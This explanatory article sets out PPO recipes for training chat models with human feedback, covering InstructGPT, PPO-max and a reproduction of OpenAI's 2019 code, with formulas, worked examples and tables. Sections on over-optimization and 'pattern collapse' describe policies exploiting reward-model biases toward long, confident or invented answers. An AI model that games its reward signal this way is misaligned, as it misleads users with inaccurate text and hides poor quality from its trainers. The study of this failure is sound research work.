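# PPO recipes for training chat models from human feedback, 2023 to 2024

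## How does PPO train a chat model, and what was left unspecified by 2023?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The best-known result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

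PPO is one step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and PPO trains the chat model to give answers that the first model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In early 2023, RLHF attracted most of the interest in the field, but the published papers omitted many of the settings that determine whether PPO works. Between July 2023 and mid 2024, several open groups published recipes, meaning full sets of algorithm choices and settings that had worked for them.

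### Three stages and four models

Training begins with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them, becoming the SFT model. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

The next stage produces a reward model, which gives a whole answer one score. Its builders take a language model and replace the output layer with one that returns a single number. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

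loss = −log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the labeler preferred, y₂ the other answer and R the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer y₁. Only this difference matters, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point has to be chosen separately. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of 0.

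PPO is the last stage. The policy, the language model in training, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers to fresh prompts, and PPO uses these answers, or rollouts, as training data. No human looks at them. Four models have to be in memory for this:

- the policy
- the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model
- the reward model, also frozen
- the critic, or value model, which predicts at each token the total reward still to come

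Training updates only the policy and the critic. In the largest InstructGPT run, the policy and reference model each had 175 billion parameters, and the reward model and critic each had 6 billion, for a total of about 362 billion. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model small partly because 175-billion-parameter versions trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for the critic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the difficulty of training at scale to the need to coordinate four models.

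### The reward for each token

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. For a chat model, the state sₜ is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. The answer ends when the policy produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or reaches a length limit.

The reward model judges complete answers, so its score R arrives only at the last token, T. Each token also carries a KL penalty, a charge for differing from the reference model:

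rₜ = −β · log[ π_old(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ], with R added when t = T

In this formula, π_old(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the token when it wrote the answer, and π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty; InstructGPT used 0.02. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over many rollouts estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The log-ratio for a single token can still be negative, in which case the token receives a small bonus.

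Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward odd text that scores well. The reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are unreliable for answers unlike any in that set. Researchers call it over-optimization when reward-model scores rise while the answers get worse by human or independent judgment.

### From rewards to advantages

PPO needs to know which tokens deserve credit for the final score. It relies on the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than the critic expected. The calculation starts with a one-step surprise:

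δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before the token, and V(sₜ₊₁) is its prediction afterward, which counts as 0 once the answer has ended. The discount γ shrinks later rewards. Ouyang and colleagues set γ = 1, which means no discount. If the critic's prediction rises after a token, δₜ is positive even before any score arrives.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up this surprise and all later ones with shrinking weights:

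Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … , up to the last token

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the one-step surprise, so its accuracy depends on the critic's. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed rewards from that token onward minus V(sₜ). Errors in the critic then cause no bias, but the estimate is noisier because it includes the randomness in sampling every later token.

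Suppose an answer has three tokens, with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and critic values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward-model score is 1.0, β is 0.05, and there is no discount.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to reference model | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward rₜ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Critic value V(sₜ) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One-step surprise δₜ | 0.09 | 0.205 | 0.18 |
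| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.447 | 0.376 | 0.18 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.475 | 0.385 | 0.18 |

The last reward is the score of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which gives 0.98. The advantages are easiest to compute from the end backward. Token 3's advantage is its reward minus the critic's prediction, 0.98 − 0.8 = 0.18. Token 2's advantage is 0.205 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.376, and token 1's is 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.376 = 0.447. With λ = 1, the factor of 0.95 drops out, and the advantages of tokens 2 and 1 become 0.385 and 0.475. As a check, the three rewards sum to 0.975, and subtracting the critic's first prediction of 0.5 leaves 0.475, which matches token 1's advantage with λ = 1.

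The choice of λ matters much more in a long answer than over three tokens. With λ = 0.95, a surprise at the end is weighted by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, when crediting a token 100 places earlier. This decay matters less for a simulated walking robot, which collects rewards throughout its run. A chat model gets nearly all its reward at the end, so with this λ the credit for its early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic.

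### Updating the policy and the critic

PPO takes several optimization steps on each batch of rollouts, so the policy soon differs from the version that wrote them. The algorithm tracks this with a ratio, ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ), where π is the policy as it now stands. Training maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Âₜ )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggested in 2017. If token 1 of the example had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, its positive advantage means that training pushes the probability up. At 0.12 the ratio reaches 1.2, and raising the probability further no longer increases the objective. If an update aimed at other tokens lowers the probability to 0.07, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the objective still pushes the probability back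 up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a probability too far in the direction the advantage favors, while still allowing training to correct moves in the wrong direction.

Clipping compares the policy with the version of itself that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. The KL penalty uses a fixed reference, the SFT model, throughout training. A policy could stay within the clipping limit in every round and still end up far from the SFT model after hundreds of rounds.

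The critic learns by regression. Its loss is the average over tokens of

( V(sₜ) − Vₜᵗᵃʳᵍ )²

where the target Vₜᵗᵃʳᵍ is the total reward that the critic should have predicted. There are two common ways to compute it. Zheng and colleagues define the target as the sum of the rewards actually observed. OpenAI's published PPO code adds the GAE advantage to the critic's old prediction. The two agree when λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 they part: for token 1 the observed rewards give a target of 0.975, and OpenAI's code would give 0.5 + 0.447 = 0.947.

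### Code choices that decide the result

Implementing these formulas faithfully still requires dozens of decisions. By 2022, three studies of games and simulated robots had shown how much the results depend on them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older, more computationally demanding algorithm that PPO refines. They found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the 2017 PPO paper had left out or barely described. These included dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, lowering the learning rate over time, and clipping the critic's predictions. The researchers ran both algorithms with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each figure below.

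| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The additions raised PPO's scores by 17 to 20 percent. When PPO and TRPO both had them, PPO led by 8 percent on Walker2d and 2 percent on Hopper, but clearly lost on Humanoid. Much of PPO's reputation for beating TRPO therefore came from code that the PPO paper hardly mentioned.

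The same study cast doubt on ratio clipping itself. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues had tested PPO on seven robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping but searched for the best combination of the other settings, and got 831 on Humanoid, 2371 on Hopper and 2867 on Walker2d. These scores are level with standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly lower on Hopper and 13 percent lower on Walker2d. Their unclipped runs used learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than their PPO runs did. The smaller steps may have partly substituted for clipping, which would explain why the two results differ so much.

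Because of such interactions, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied related settings together instead of one at a time in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They covered more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five robotics tasks. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights, a detail that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, raising performance on Humanoid by 66 percent. Normalizing the robot's observations, which means rescaling them by their mean and standard deviation, was crucial on four of the five tasks. Normalizing the critic's values helped on four tasks and hurt on Walker2d, while normalizing the advantages made little difference. Clipping the critic's loss, a standard part of OpenAI's code, made results worse at every threshold they tried.

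Andrychowicz and colleagues' result for Walker2d conflicts with an earlier one from Engstrom and colleagues, who found that a related form of normalization helped there. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the results differed because they had turned off clipping of the critic's loss. If so, the result of even a careful ablation (an experiment that adds or removes one component to measure its effect) can depend on the other settings used.

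The third study, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), set out to reproduce PPO exactly. It lists 13 core details, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robotics, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for a special type of action. OpenAI's results had changed as its code changed over the years. On the Atari game Breakout, the 2017 paper reported a score of about 275, a later version of the code scored 114, and the final version scored 409. One of the 37 details is a constant in the optimizer, which OpenAI had set to 0.00001. The 2017 paper does not mention it, and users could change it only by editing the source code.

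### What carried over to language models

A team training a language model could not take its settings directly from this work, because many of the influential ones have no direct counterpart there. Text needs no observation normalization. The policy starts from a trained SFT model, so its last layer cannot be initialized with small random weights. The discount, which Andrychowicz and colleagues ranked among the most important settings, was 1 in InstructGPT. The ICLR Blog Track post warned that even within traditional reinforcement learning, conclusions from robotics might not hold for Atari.

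Settings that do carry over, such as advantage normalization, can behave differently. If the three advantages of the worked example at λ = 0.95 made up a whole batch, normalizing them would give roughly 1.00, 0.37 and −1.37. Token 3 did better than the critic expected, but normalization would make its advantage negative, so training would make the token less likely. A real batch contains thousands of tokens, so the shift depends on the other answers in it. The robotics evidence that normalization hardly matters came from tasks with a very different pattern of rewards.

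The InstructGPT paper gave part of the recipe. Besides β and ε, Ouyang and colleagues reported 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, or 500 rounds of training. They split each batch into eight minibatches and passed over it once. They started the critic from the reward model, and in the main version they mixed in updates on ordinary internet text to preserve the model's other skills. Their appendix on the PPO stage gives no value for λ or the policy's peak learning rate. It also doesn't specify whether they normalized advantages or clipped the critic's loss, or how they scored an answer that hit the length limit before an EOS token.

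Zheng and colleagues could still write in 2023 that the way to stabilize RLHF training with language models "remains unknown". The recipes that set out to supply it were:

- 2023: PPO-max
- 2024: Huang, Liu and Von Werra, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*
- 2024: *Back to Basics*
- 2024: *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*
- 2024: *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

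## What does PPO-max keep from PPO, and why?

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance published PPO-max, the earliest of these recipes, in July 2023. They started with a plain version of PPO, which they call vanilla PPO, and tested additions from earlier work on games, robots and language models. They then combined the ones that seemed to make training most stable. Their main conclusion is that the policy needs a constraint to keep it near the SFT model, and they recommend using the KL penalty for this.

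### Models and settings

The tests used a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Zheng and colleagues started with OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B with extra training on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a million examples of instructions and conversations to produce the SFT model.

The Chinese reward model was trained on 39,000 pairs of answers compared by hired annotators, 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. A separate English reward model was trained on 160,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. Besides using the usual comparison loss, both models were trained to predict the text of the preferred answer word by word.

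The reward models' accuracy barely improved after the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, but starting PPO with a 200-step reward model gave poor results. Two reward models can therefore agree with human choices about equally often but differ in how well they work for PPO.

The PPO runs shared these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 for helpfulness, 8,000 for harmlessness |
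| Answers sampled per round | 128 |
| Answers per update | 32 |
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Critic learning rate | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate warmup | first 10 percent of steps |
| λ | 0.9 |

One pass over 128 answers gives four updates. The team compared settings on a random subset of the data and stopped each run once they could judge the method. The runs therefore show how training behaves under each setting, but not how good the policy could eventually become.

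### Pattern collapse

With vanilla PPO, higher reward-model scores did not mean better answers when human raters and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's. The policy had settled into a few fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, a form of over-optimization. The usual measures did not reveal it, since the training loss settled and the reward-model score kept rising.

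The reward models' mistakes suggest where such patterns come from. The team examined the test pairs where the models' scores differed most from human preferences. In Chinese, the reward model gave higher scores to much longer answers, many of which contained invented facts. In English, it gave lower scores to answers that acknowledged a lack of information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the annotator preferred a reply that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to an inaccurate one that called the dish a porridge. PPO strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly, so a small bias toward length or confidence can grow over thousands of updates.

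Since neither the reward nor the loss gave any warning, the team looked for signs in the policy itself. They settled on three measures:

- the KL divergence from the reference model
- the average length of an answer
- perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token

A perplexity of 5 means the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. The collapsed policy wrote longer answers with lower perplexity, so it was producing its most common patterns with growing certainty. Its answers had also become unlike the reward model's training data, so their reward scores meant little.

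Longer answers alone don't prove that a run has collapsed. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in every run, including the stable ones, and the researchers suspected that a bias in the reward model caused this. KL divergence is also hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic's researchers had reported that reward-model scores rise roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence, but the Fudan team found only a weak relationship in smaller models.

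Another sign was the distribution of scores on held-out prompts, which stayed the same while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best version of a policy should appear before the collapse.

### Rescaling the rewards

One way to stop the policy from chasing extreme scores is to make those scores less extreme. Zheng and colleagues tried two methods. Reward scaling divides each reward by a running standard deviation. Reward normalization with clipping also subtracts the mean, then cuts off everything beyond a threshold δ:

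r̃ = clip( (R − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

Suppose that past scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Three answers would then receive these rewards:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 1.7 | 3 | 8 |
| After scaling | 1.13 | 2 | 5.33 |
| After normalization | −0.2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| After normalization and clipping at δ = 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

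In the experiments, training went much the same with and without scaling, although Engstrom and colleagues had listed it among the additions that helped PPO on simulated robots. This may be because scaling leaves answer C just as far ahead of the others in relative terms, as the table shows, so a policy that has learned to get extreme scores still benefits from them.

Normalization with clipping did steady training. At δ = 0.3, answer C gets no more reward than answer B, so the policy has no incentive to chase extreme scores. But clipping also removes a lot of information. If scores follow a bell curve, about 76 percent of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, and those answers would all receive a reward of exactly 0.3 or −0.3. The policy would learn little beyond whether an answer was above or below average.

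This strict limit only delayed the problem. The monitoring measures kept drifting, and the researchers expected pattern collapse with longer training. Looser thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher reward-model scores later in the run, but the researchers did not take those scores as evidence of better answers. They recommended combining a loose threshold with another constraint on the policy.

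Normalizing and clipping the advantages, which PPO does within each minibatch, had a similar effect to normalizing and clipping the rewards. The researchers found the clipping threshold harder to tune for advantages and preferred to apply these steps to the rewards.

They also warned against piling up such operations. In a set of combined tests, changes to the advantages conflicted with clipping of the critic's loss. Two combinations converged:

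- reward scaling with a clipped critic loss
- normalization and clipping of both rewards and advantages, with no clipping of the critic's loss

PPO-max normalizes and clips rewards, and also clips the critic's loss. This combination can evidently work, since PPO-max trained stably. But PPO-max also uses a KL penalty and a pre-trained critic, so its success doesn't show whether clipping the critic's loss helped.

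### Holding the policy near the SFT model

The KL penalty had the clearest effect on long runs. With β = 0.05, Zheng and colleagues saw a marked correction late in training, where runs that relied on clipped rewards had kept drifting. Anthropic had reported no significant effect from a much weaker penalty of 0.001. When Zheng and colleagues varied β, they found that the weaker the penalty, the higher the reward-model scores and the further the policy moved from the SFT model.

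The strength of a KL penalty with β = 0.05 depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards are clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, a change in behavior can raise the reward by at most 0.6. A total log-ratio of 12 over the answer brings a penalty of exactly 0.6, so on average a policy cannot achieve a net gain by drifting further than that. Without clipping, answer C's normalized reward of 4 would offset the penalty for a log-ratio of 80.

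The team was surprised that answers could improve a great deal while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. This can happen when PPO changes the probabilities of only a few tokens. Suppose the SFT model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal half the time, and PPO raises this to 95 percent. The KL divergence at that token is about 0.49, but if the other 199 tokens of the answer keep their old probabilities, the average is only 0.0025 per token.

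All the runs with a KL penalty fluctuated at the start, except in an experiment on importance sampling, PPO's use of the probability ratio to correct for answers that an older policy wrote. The researchers fixed the old policy at the reference model, as if the store of past answers never emptied. They expected serious trouble but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding the KL penalty made training even steadier, but the final policy was worse. PPO-max therefore keeps only a small store of recent answers.

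An entropy bonus is a different kind of constraint that needs no reference model. Entropy is zero when the policy assigns all probability to one next token and highest when it assigns every token the same probability. Rewarding entropy should discourage the narrow, repetitive behavior of pattern collapse, but too much entropy can turn the output into gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy peaks at about 10.4, where the policy picks tokens uniformly at random.

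Zheng and colleagues clipped the entropy bonus at a threshold to keep it from growing too large, and gave it a weight of 0.01. With the right threshold, it kept training stable over the long run, as the KL penalty did, but changing the threshold by only 10 percent made training fail. The team suggested that this sensitivity to settings and code could explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about whether an entropy bonus helps. They saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty and recommended against the bonus.

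Ratio clipping, the feature most closely associated with PPO, mattered little. Different values of ε gave similar results, and none kept training stable the way the KL penalty did. This makes sense because clipping doesn't stop small changes from adding up from batch to batch. The low learning rate may also have kept most ratios well inside the limit, though the researchers did not test this.

It is not entirely clear whether PPO-max clips the ratio. Zheng and colleagues discuss the clipped objective as an alternative to PPO and omit it from their list of PPO-max's parts, but their formula for PPO with added pretraining text includes it.

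They also tested global gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when its overall size exceeds a limit. They could hardly tell the runs apart, but PPO-max has clipping on by default.

### Getting the critic ready

Zheng and colleagues set λ to 0.9 because most earlier implementations had used a similar setup. They also tested the two extremes. At λ = 0 the estimates varied less but training was numerically less stable, and at λ = 1 the estimates were noisier. These results support avoiding the extremes, but they don't show that 0.9 is better than other values in between.

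That choice makes the advantage estimate depend even more on the critic than it does at λ = 0.95. A prediction error 100 tokens later contributes only about 0.003 percent of its size to the estimate, down from 0.6 percent.

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model. This is an imperfect fit because a reward model scores complete answers, while a critic has to make predictions from unfinished ones. The team tried starting from the SFT model instead, with a random output layer. The results differed somewhat early in training but were otherwise much the same, so PPO can evidently train the critic from either starting point.

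Pre-training the critic had a more visible benefit. Only the critic learns at first, until its prediction error is close to zero, and then the policy starts to change. The researchers found that this made training more stable, and they credited better advantage estimates. They suspected that the first updates in ordinary PPO mostly fit the critic while the policy receives no consistent direction. They recommended critic pre-training as a replacement for learning-rate warmup.

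The instructions for this step don't specify how low the error should be, so users have to decide. The error normally can't reach zero on fresh answers, because one prompt can lead to answers with different scores. If half of them score 1 and half score 0, the best prediction at the start is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. In March 2024, someone asked on OpenLMLab's project page how to do this training.

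The policy's starting point mattered far more than the critic's. Applying PPO directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, badly degraded its language ability, and its answers earned lower rewards than the SFT model's.

### The recipe step by step

The full PPO-max procedure draws on these tests, but some steps have much more support than others:

| Step | What PPO-max does | Evidence for the choice |
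|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the policy and reference model from the SFT model | Training failed without SFT |
| 2 | Starts the critic from the reward model | The SFT model worked about as well |
| 3 | Trains the critic alone | More stable, in a test on vanilla PPO |
| 4 | Samples answers into a small buffer | No direct test of different sizes |
| 5 | Normalizes and clips rewards, using running statistics | More stable, but only for a time when used alone |
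| 6 | Adds the KL penalty | Stable over longer runs |
| 7 | Updates the critic with a clipped loss | Tested only in combinations, with mixed results |
| 8 | Updates the policy with an added loss on pretraining text | Less loss of knowledge on an exam |
| 9 | Limits the overall size of each gradient | No visible difference |

The running statistics in step 5 preserve how a batch's rewards compare with earlier ones. Suppose past rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the policy improves until a new batch averages 3.5. Normalized with the past statistics, the new batch has an average reward of 1 before clipping. If PPO subtracted the batch's own mean instead, the average would be 0 and the rewards would no longer reflect the improvement.

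PPO-max adds the KL penalty in step 6, after normalization in step 5, so a change in the spread of reward-model scores does not change the penalty.

In step 7, clipping usually means that moving a prediction more than a set distance from its old value in one round does not lower the critic's loss any further. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found this harmful in robotics. Zheng and colleagues did not report how PPO-max performs without this clipping.

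The added loss in step 8 follows InstructGPT. The researchers tested its effect with C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, but they fell less with the added loss. In that comparison, "PPO-max" refers to the model without the added loss, even though the researchers include that loss in their description of the recipe.

They reported a PPO-max run of 10,000 steps without a collapse.

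### How good were the resulting models?

Human raters compared answers from one English and one Chinese model, each trained with PPO-max, with those of the matching SFT models on prompts not used in training. On harmlessness, they preferred the English PPO model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent. On helpfulness, the figures were 44 percent and 30 percent. The rest were presumably ties. The Chinese model also improved on both measures. Evaluation with GPT-4 gave broadly similar results, with more ties on the English harmlessness prompts.

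The gain in harmlessness is too large to be due to chance results on a few prompts. The gain in helpfulness is less certain, because Zheng and colleagues did not say how many prompts the raters saw. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of 14 points with 100 prompts, but would be unlikely to with 200.

The team also compared its models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. PPO reduced the share of prompts on which the SFT models lost to ChatGPT from 45 to 24 percent in English and from 37 to 29 percent in Chinese. In their introduction, the researchers describe their models' alignment as comparable to ChatGPT's, which goes further than these results support. They later acknowledge that their models still lag behind.

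The way the researchers generated answers for evaluation could have hidden signs of collapse. They penalized repeated tokens and adjusted for length. They did this for all their models, so the comparison was fair, but a policy prone to repeating itself would have looked better than it was.

### Limits of the evidence

These outcomes show that PPO-max improved on the SFT models, but not that it beat simpler versions of PPO, because the raters never compared PPO-max with those versions. Vanilla PPO, stopped before pattern collapse, would have been a particularly useful baseline. The team says a policy should be at its best at that point, and stopping early requires none of PPO-max's additions.

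The evidence for individual components consists mostly of training curves, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Large effects, such as the failure without SFT, probably don't depend on the seed, but smaller ones might, including the early wobbles and the slight differences between critic starting points.

The choice of measures also favors some components. A KL penalty directly lowers KL divergence, so a low KL divergence in those runs is not independent evidence of success. Answer length and perplexity are better tests, but these measures track stability, and the importance-sampling experiment showed that the steadiest training can produce a worse policy. The researchers acknowledge that they focused more on stability than on final quality.

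The team did not test PPO-max by removing each component in turn. They changed the full recipe in only a few tests, which varied the critic's starting point, supervised fine-tuning and the loss on pretraining text. They tested critic pre-training on vanilla PPO, so its benefit alongside a KL penalty and clipped rewards is unknown. Some parts of PPO-max may be unnecessary once the others are in place. The findings may also depend on scale, since the team did not study how model size or the amount of data affects the results.

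Other groups could not repeat the main tests exactly, because the developers withheld the Chinese SFT model those tests started from. The team cited unspecified limitations and told users to supply their own model. The project page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), did offer the PPO code, both reward models, and the English model before and after PPO. The code for training reward models followed in January 2024.

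The published code matches the written recipe in outline. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Why High RM Scores Don't Guarantee Better LLMs*, reproduces some of its lines. They include the per-token KL penalty and the added pretraining loss, as well as separate switches for:

- normalizing rewards and advantages
- clipping rewards and advantages
- clipping the critic's loss
- clipping the policy's loss
- adding an entropy term

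A program with these switches can run PPO-max or many other versions of PPO. The reproduced lines do not include the default settings, so they don't show whether PPO-max clips the ratio or normalizes advantages. Those defaults matter because Zheng and colleagues refer readers to the code for detailed settings, and their description of the final recipe omits details such as the value of the reward-clipping threshold.

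*Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a version of the work with fewer authors, was presented in December 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and won a best-paper award there. Its abstract repeats the July conclusions almost word for word and mentions no change to the recipe. It omits the paragraph about releasing the code.

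## What did it take to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 results?

In October 2023, three months after PPO-max, Huang and colleagues tried another way of finding the missing settings. They rebuilt a system whose code OpenAI had released and compared it with the original by running both. Their post on the Hugging Face blog lists the details they found in OpenAI's code.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train GPT-2 on four writing tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive tone ("sentiment") and the other with vivid physical detail ("descriptiveness"). Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 choices were enough to train a useful reward model. People preferred the PPO model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness.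 The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues reproduced only the two continuation tasks.

### Matching the released code

The team aimed to match OpenAI's learning curves, graphs of the reward, KL divergence and other measures over a training run. OpenAI's released code differs from the 2019 paper in several settings. Edits by an outside user, gwern (2019), in *Preference learning for ABC music generation* show some of the code's original values.

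| Continuation tasks | 2019 paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 size | 774 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
| Answers per round | 1,024 | 512 |
| Total answers | 2 million | 1 million |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL target, descriptiveness | 6 | 6 |
| KL target, sentiment | 10 | 6 |

Both versions come to about 1,950 rounds of training.

Even running the old code was hard. It needed a machine with eight 32 GB Nvidia V100 GPUs, which the team could find only on Amazon's cloud service. It ran out of memory on 16 GB cards, and its old version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, did not work with the newer A100 GPUs. OpenAI no longer maintains the code and warns that it may not run, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

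The new version uses PyTorch, the library most open projects had moved to. The project page, *lm-human-preference-details* by vwxyzjn, has curves for ten random seeds per task, and they follow OpenAI's closely.

Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so the team used a similar public collection of books for all its runs, including those of OpenAI's own code. The matching curves therefore show that the two programs behave alike on the same data. They don't confirm the 2019 results with human judges, because those came from a larger model and the team did not retest them.

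Poor writing could score high in either program. In one sentiment run of OpenAI's code, a continuation that included "You are a good man. You are a right man." scored 2.20, more than two standard deviations above the original model's average.

### Getting the probabilities right

A mistake in computing token probabilities affects both the probability ratio and the KL penalty.

Padding is one source of mistakes. A GPU processes many prompts at once, and OpenAI's code makes them all 64 tokens long by cutting long ones and filling short ones with a padding token. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers often use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead. OpenAI used a token ID outside the model's vocabulary, which keeps padding distinct from a real end of text.

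GPT-2 also uses each token's position in the text. Suppose a prompt consists of one real token and two padding tokens, followed by a three-token answer. Counting every token from 0 would put the answer at positions 3, 4 and 5. OpenAI's code skips the padding and puts the answer at positions 1, 2 and 3. Without this correction, the same answer to the same prompt would get different probabilities depending on the amount of padding.

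To match OpenAI's numbers using Hugging Face's Transformers library, Huang and colleagues had to pad inputs on the left and supply the position IDs themselves. During generation, they had to leave the position IDs out because the library already adjusts them. According to a comment in their code, supplying them at that stage made generation collapse.

OpenAI's 2019 code always samples exactly 24 tokens, even if the policy produces an EOS token earlier. The Transformers library can stop at the EOS token, so reproducing the results required turning that off. Otherwise, the reproduction would have trained on shorter answers than the original. OpenAI's later summarization code does stop at the EOS token.

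The sampling temperature matters too. The policy samples tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, by 0.7 before converting them to probabilities. With only two possible tokens, whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1 and 81 percent at 0.7. A program that applies the temperature only while sampling would record 73 percent for a token that the policy samples 81 percent of the time. In the team's informal test without this scaling, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

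Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would cause a similar mismatch. The policy could give the same token different probabilities on two passes even if its weights hadn't changed, and PPO would treat the difference as a change in the policy. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off for both the policy and the reward model, although a rate of 0.1 had worked best for their supervised models.

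The code also gives each of the eight GPUs its own random seed, so that they sample different answers. But it shuffles the prompts with the same seed on every GPU, which Huang and colleagues believe is a bug.

### Setting the scale of the rewards

OpenAI's code fixes both the zero point and the spread of the reward model's scores by multiplying each score R by a gain g and adding a bias b:

reward = gR + b, where g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ

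Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores on answers from the original language model. gwern's edits show that the code uses 256 answers to estimate them. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then g is 0.67 and b is −2, so a raw score of 4.5 becomes a reward of 1.

The code sets the reward scale once before training the reward model and again afterward. The scale then stays fixed during PPO, so a reward of 1 means the same thing throughout a run. PPO-max instead scales rewards using running statistics.

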